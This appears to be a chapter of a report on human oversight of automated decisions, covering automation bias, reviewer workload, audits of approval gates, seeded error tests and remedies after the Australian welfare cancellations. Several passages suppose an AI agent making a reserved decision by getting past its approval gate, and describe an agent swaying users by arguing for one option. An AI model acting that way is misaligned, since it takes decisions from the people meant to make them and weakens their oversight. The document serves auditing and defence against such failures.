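In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of several language models. The combined lists were more accurate than those of physicians or models alone, mainly because physicians and models made different kinds of error. The physicians had worked without AI, which kept their judgements independent. Newer models make fewer errors, so physicians may now add less.

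### Reasons for agreeing

Requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the system, as well as when they override it, may also make them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

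But software can now supply the reasons as well. Most participants in the farming trial repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, so a well-written justification is poor evidence that the reviewer thought about the case. The insurer could instead require handlers to cite a fact from the file that the software's summary left out, or to give the best argument for the opposite result. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute much of the agent's influence to the fact that it argued for only one option. The agent could therefore present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, though the trial tested neither change.

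### Training and experience

Training is a popular remedy because an employer can buy it without changing anyone's workload, but the evidence for it is rather weak. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts and can't be prevented by training or instructions. The physicians in Pakistan are a more recent example. In the farming trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

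Decision-support systems sometimes reduce skilled people's accuracy more than beginners', because skilled people are more accurate to begin with. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

Practice with real failures seems more useful than general warnings. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people exposed to automation failures during training later checked the system's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. An insurer could show new handlers 20 past claims that its software got wrong and have them find the errors. It should repeat the exercise after each major update, because the new version may make different mistakes.

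### How much time reviewers need

Suppose an insurer gives one handler 240 claims to review in an eight-hour day. That leaves two minutes per claim. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the insurer needs five handlers for the same claims.

Five reviewers is a minimum, because it assumes that each one reads files for eight hours without a break. If each reviewer has 400 minutes a day for claims, the insurer needs six. If the insurer also sends disagreements to a second handler, about 23 claims a day need another ten minutes each, at the rate in the example above, and the number rises to seven.

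An insurer that can afford only one reviewer has to reduce the number of claims that need review. Of its 240 claims a day, its software would refuse about a fifth, or 48. Reviewing those properly, at ten minutes each, would take one person eight hours without a break, or more realistically would need some part-time help. The software would approve the other 192 alone. Spreading the same eight hours over all 240 claims would leave only two minutes for each, including those the software would refuse.

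The insurer should base the ten-minute figure on measurement. It can time several experienced handlers as they assess a sample of claims without seeing the software's recommendation. It should look at the spread as well as the average, since a burst pipe may take five minutes and a disputed fire an hour. It also has to protect the review time it sets. When a storm doubles the number of claims, refusals should wait for a reviewer instead of each getting half the time. The insurer should not give reviewers telephone duty in quiet periods if that duty will continue when claims pick up.

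It is less certain that time pressure makes automation bias more common. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024) tested 28 trained pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not make this significantly more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Whatever its effect on automation bias, handlers still need enough time to read the pages they are checking.

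### Freedom to disagree

A handler with enough time may still agree with the software because disagreeing is risky. If the handler approves a claim against its advice and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, a manager will ask why, but probably nobody will ask about an honest customer who was refused on its advice. So a sensible handler may follow a recommendation they think is probably wrong. Nevada's plan to investigate referees who departed from its software's rulings would have had this effect, and so would the target that UnitedHealth's managers allegedly set for keeping close to its software's estimates.

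This remedy has less experimental evidence behind it than the others. The hotline staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval, so a small obstacle does not always stop people from overriding a system. But they were deciding whether a child might be in danger, and a handler may not make the same effort over a damaged carpet.

The insurer can reduce the risk by letting handlers override the software without anyone else's approval and by leaving agreement with the software out of their appraisals. Managers should examine a sample of agreements as well as overrides, and judge both by what the file showed at the time. A handler who reasonably trusted a convincing forgery did no worse than the software that also accepted it. The insurer should not set a minimum number of overrides, because handlers short of the quota near the end of the month will reverse correct results to meet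 it.

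## Testing whether the limits hold

Even if handlers have enough time and are free to disagree, an insurer doesn't know whether every refusal reaches them or whether they catch the software's errors. An audit should examine the two separately, because a refusal letter sent without a handler's approval breaks the rule even if the refusal was correct, and handlers can approve every letter without improving any decisions.

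### Tracing decisions back to a person

The auditor should start with what happened to customers and work back to the approvals. An auditor who starts with the approval log will see only decisions that passed through the approval gate, and will miss any that went around it. For the home insurer, the audit has five steps:

1. List every refusal letter, reduced payment and closed claim, using records from the letter and payment systems instead of the agent's own log.
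2. Look for refusals that left no letter, such as claims that have waited months for a reply.
3. Find the approval for each outcome.
4. Check that the approval came first, that the handler had authority on that date, and that the letter matches the version the handler approved.
5. Investigate every outcome that fails these checks.

The auditor has to match individual decisions to their approvals, because equal totals can hide a breach. Suppose the insurer sent 2,000 refusal letters in a quarter and its handlers approved 2,000. If five of the approved letters never went out, five others went out without approval. Software can do most of this matching for every decision, which leaves the auditor more time to read files.

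Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way to validate AI agents in drug development that also suits this audit. They want records that let an auditor reconstruct which sources an agent used, which tools it called, which decisions it left to people and where a safeguard stopped it. They also assess an agent's risk both by what it is supposed to do and by what its passwords and connections would let it do if a control failed. The insurer's auditor can test what the agent is able to do by trying every available route to make it refuse a claim in a copy of the system.

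### When the log contains the wrong decision

An Australian case shows why an official's name in the log is not enough to show that a person made the decision. Australians on unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as attending appointments, and those who repeatedly fail to do so can lose their payments. A Services Australia official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded no reasonable excuse, the computer system automatically cancelled the payment.

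The law required this until April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may". From then on, officials also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but came later that day might not deserve to lose their income. But nobody changed the system, and officials continued to consider only the excuse. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the government unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people before it paused these cancellations in July 2024.

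The agencies' own quality checks missed the error. An auditor looking for human involvement would probably have found an official's decision in each case, but that decision was about the excuse, not the cancellation. Auditors should therefore write down exactly which decision the current law reserves for a person, then look for evidence that a person made it.

### What no recorded breach proves

If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no breach, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true breach rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of finding none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of decisions checked gives roughly the same upper bound. An organisation that makes 200,000 such decisions a year could still have about 200 breaches a year, and it would need to check 30,000 decisions and find no breach to lower the upper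 bound to 0.01%.

This calculation assumes that the auditor samples independently from all the decisions and recognises every breach in the sample. Checking 3,000 decisions from one week doesn't meet the first condition, because a faulty update might have affected a different week. A sample from the approval log doesn't meet it either, since a decision that bypassed the gate may not be in the log. The Australian quality checks didn't meet the second condition, so a larger sample would not have helped. The result is also weak evidence about the next version of the software.

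Even if the estimated breach rate is tiny, the insurer should find out how any breach happened, because a single one proves that a decision can get past the gate.

### Seeded tests in airports and laboratories

An organisation can test whether review changes anything by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. US airports have used these "seeded tests" for years. GAO's *Aviation Security* describes software that adds fictional guns or explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Screeners who identify less than a target share of these items in a month must take more training. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checks, can replace images that are too easy and reconsider those that seem unrealistically hard.

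The airport programme also shows that a test can lapse unnoticed. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results in 2013. The TSA said the test software had been off for a long time because it had not worked with some new X-ray machines. An insurer should check after every update that its tests still run.

US clinical laboratories receive test samples from an outside organisation, which withholds the correct results. The rule reproduced in *Proficiency Testing Attestation* requires the staff who normally do the testing to process these samples with the regular patient workload. The analyst and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that they did so. But no outside observer is present, and G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions Into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban* notes that the system relies largely on honour. Laboratory staff know which samples are tests and could take extra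 care with them, whereas screeners see the fictional gun during their ordinary work.

### Building a planted error

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes how to test an AI system's judgement in science. People establish the right answer independently, keep a verified original and introduce one known change. An organisation can test its human reviewers the same way. The insurer could take a closed claim for a burst pipe that two experienced handlers, working separately, agreed to pay. It would change the customer's details and alter the software's summary to describe a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The plumber's report in the file would still describe a sudden burst, so a handler who reads it should notice the conflict and pay the claim.

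The test should include missing information as well as false statements. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People may find omissions difficult too, so the insurer could remove a page from a file and see whether anyone asks for it. Litvak did not count false alarms, but the insurer should, by including unaltered claims. Otherwise a handler who reverses every recommendation would get a perfect score.

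The insurer should also choose errors that could do serious harm. GAO found that only one of the TSA's 30 covert test scenarios in the year to September 2017 involved expedited screening lanes, although the TSA's own risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through them. The insurer can find suitable errors in successful appeals and past software faults.

Testers should plant errors before the software decides which claims a person sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the software pays a fraudulent claim without sending it to a handler, the insurer misses the error, however good its handlers are.

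### What 50 planted errors can show

Suppose the insurer plants 50 errors over several months and its handlers catch 30. The detection rate is 60%, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 72%. If they caught 120 out of 200, the rate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

Even 46% is far above the 14.8% at which reviewing every claim broke even in the earlier example, so the insurer has good reason to continue. But it can't conclude that handlers catch 60% of real errors, because the interval accounts for chance but not for a badly designed test, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

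The results are also a poor basis for ranking individual handlers. If ten handlers each received five planted errors, the interval for the catch rate of a handler who caught three would run from about 23% to 88%. The TSA must take a screener off a duty after one failed covert test until the screener has retrained, which may be reasonable when the next mistake could let a bomb through. The insurer can offer training after a miss, but it should not discipline someone based on five claims.

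### When reviewers suspect a test

People who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, which makes the results look too good. In all three six-month periods that GAO examined, the TSA's local teams recorded higher detection rates at passenger checkpoints than visiting teams from headquarters did with the same kinds of test. The TSA had earlier said that such differences arose partly because airports struggled to keep local tests secret. Its inspectors now test several checkpoints at once and then leave, because word spreads quickly among screeners.

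The insurer could have someone outside the claims department plant the errors at irregular intervals. *Known Good, Known Bad* also compares neutral conditions with an explicit audit, and the insurer could adapt this step by telling handlers about some audits in advance. If handlers catch 60% of the planted errors normally and 85% when they know about the audit, they can find many of the errors they usually miss, so the insurer should look at their workload before sending them for training.

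Handlers' suspicion that they are being tested is less of a problem if the tests never stop, because their extra care then becomes part of the normal process. Airports use fictional threats partly to keep screeners attentive. But a handler who expects tests might dismiss a strange but genuine claim as one, so the insurer should plant errors rarely enough that an odd claim is usually real.

### Planting errors safely

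An organisation should never test its staff by putting an error into a real person's case. If the insurer altered a customer's file and the handler missed the change, the customer could lose money. The insurer should instead use invented claims or altered copies of closed ones, with names and other identifying details changed. A hospital has even more reason to keep test errors out of real records, since another doctor might act on a false entry before anyone removed it.

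The letter and payment systems must also block planted claims, using a list that handlers can't see. After each test, a second person should check that no letter or payment went out. The tests also take handlers' time away from real customers. At ten minutes each, 50 planted claims take more than eight hours.

The insurer can tell handlers that it plants errors, why it does so and what happens to the results, without revealing which claims are tests. Handlers who fear punishment may reverse doubtful recommendations to protect themselves, which would harm honest customers and make the detection rate look better than it is.

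### Agreement rates and seconds per case

Seeded tests take work, so managers often rely on figures the software already collects, such as how often reviewers agree with its decisions. The table shows three hypothetical handlers working with the insurer's software, which gets 400 of 10,000 claims wrong.

| Handler | Agreement with the software | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 400 |
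| Reverses 400 claims at random | 96% | About 16 of 400 |
| Finds every error and reverses nothing else | 96% | 400 of 400 |

The random handler and the perfect one have the same agreement rate. If the software improves until only 1% of its results are wrong, the perfect handler will agree with it 99% of the time, and a manager who looks only at that figure may suspect the handler of laziness.

Time per case is a similarly weak measure of attention. A handler who approves a 20-page file in two seconds almost certainly didn't read it then, but may have studied it the day before. One who takes ten minutes may have left the file open during a phone call. Handlers' confidence is no more reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking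 for evidence of particular faults.

Unusual figures still help a manager decide where to look. If one team agrees with the software 99.8% of the time and takes 40 seconds per claim, the manager should read some of its files and send it more planted errors.

### Three measures for reserved decisions

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that companies building AI agents report three figures or records, which other organisations could also use. One is the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people override. For example, an AI company could have an agent propose releasing a model that lacks a required safety test, then see whether the responsible executive refuses. According to the report, no company had yet published a comparable test of the people who review its agents' work.

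Another measure is the time from a problem to its remedy, which the report divides into three parts: from the agent's action to the software's alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. If the total grows, the separate times show where cases are waiting. They also show whether reviewers have enough capacity. Staff who read 50 flagged records a week would need almost two years to read 5,000 from one incident at that rate.

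The TSA's covert tests show why response time should be measured until the problem is fixed. By September 2018, the agency had not formally resolved any of the nine security weaknesses that the tests had identified since 2015. GAO recommended time frames for the main steps, and the government added them. The insurer should likewise measure response time until the customer has a correct decision, because closing an internal ticket does not help the customer.

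The report also calls for a description of every case in which an agent made a reserved decision. The insurer's record should state what the agent did, how it got past the gate, whom it affected and when each person received a new decision. A department that must report breaches may be tempted not to look for them, so someone independent should check the record. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends outside examination for the same reason.

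### Testing what happens over months

A test in the first week can't show how reviewers will behave after they have seen thousands of recommendations. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that advises people and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. The paper defines four effects, which the table shows for an invented trial in its sixth month, when handlers who have never had advice decide 80% of claims correctly.

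| Effect | Handlers compared | Correct decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Those getting advice for the first time, with those who never had it | 88% and 80% | +8 points |
| Habituation | Those who have had advice throughout, with those getting it for the first time | 83% and 88% | −5 points |
| Global | Those who have had advice throughout, with those who never had it | 83% and 80% | +3 points |
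| Skilling | Those who have just lost the advice, with those who never had it | 76% and 80% | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a one-day trial would have shown a gain of eight points, but only three remained after six months. Judging by the skilling effect, handlers would do worse during an outage than if they had never used the software.

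To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. It randomly assigns some people to have advice throughout and others never to have it. The rest start or stop receiving it at different times. Many trials instead show each person advice on some cases and hide it on others. That can give the wrong answer, because someone who has grown used to advice may decide differently even when it is hidden.

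The proposed design needs more participants to reach the same precision, and so far the evidence for it comes from mathematics and simulations. It also assumes that the software stays the same during the trial, which would be hard to ensure with a language model that its maker updates every few months. A smaller organisation could at least repeat its seeded test after one, six and twelve months, though it could not separate the effects of habituation from those of other changes, such as new staff.

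### Responding to a breach

When an audit finds that a reserved decision took effect without a person making it, the organisation must stop the process that produced it and any other process that can produce the same result. The Australian government paused cancellations under one legal provision in July 2024, but the system cancelled 45 more people's payments under another provision before the government paused those too in September.

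It should then search its records for everyone affected, going back to the date the fault began. If it waited for complaints, it would miss people who don't know that anything went wrong. In the Australian case, the search had to start from April 2022, when the law changed, because the software had not changed.

A person must decide each case again from the evidence, without treating the earlier result as the default. If the decision took away someone's income, the organisation should restore that income first. The Australian unemployment payment is below the poverty line, so a claimant who loses it may be unable to pay rent while an official reconsiders. When a fault affects hundreds of people in the same way, correcting it for all of them at once may be faster and fairer than making each one apply. The Ombudsman suggested that the agencies plan for such group corrections.

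Australia also had difficulty remedying its unlawful cancellation of welfare payments. According to ACOSS (2025), a welfare organisation that had complained about the cancellations, the Ombudsman's second report found the government's approach to those affected unfair. In December 2025, the employment department accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government also announced A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers. That money may prevent further unlawful cancellations, but hiring officials does not by itself compensate people who lost payments in 2022.

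The organisation should tell each person what went wrong, what it has now decided and how to challenge the new decision. It also has to correct the cause, which may lie outside the software. In Australia, the department's policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the amendment. Someone had to compare the new law with the system and rewrite the procedure; a better approval gate would not have helped. The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the department was satisfied that they would comply with the law. Before restarting, the organisation should also repeat the test that exposed the breach.

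### How people can contest a decision

An audit will miss some errors that the person affected can see at once, such as a wrong income figure. UK law gives people a way to report such errors when a significant decision is fully automated, even if the organisation meant a person to make it. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that the organisation must tell the person how it reached the decision in their case. A general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors counted against them.

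The person can then use a single request to add evidence, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The reviewer needs the original data as well as any new evidence. Spot checks do not satisfy this duty, because the right belongs to the person who asks. The organisation must act without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month.

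A month is a long time for someone whose benefit has stopped, so an office should set shorter deadlines for urgent cases. It should also let people object by phone or on paper, since those who struggle with online forms may be the ones the software assessed wrongly.

The ICO advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions that people challenge, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. Few challenges, or few successful ones, are weaker evidence that the system works properly, because people may not have understood the letter about their decision, or the reviewer may have copied the original result. The organisation can check the reviewers by adding cases with deliberate errors to the appeals.
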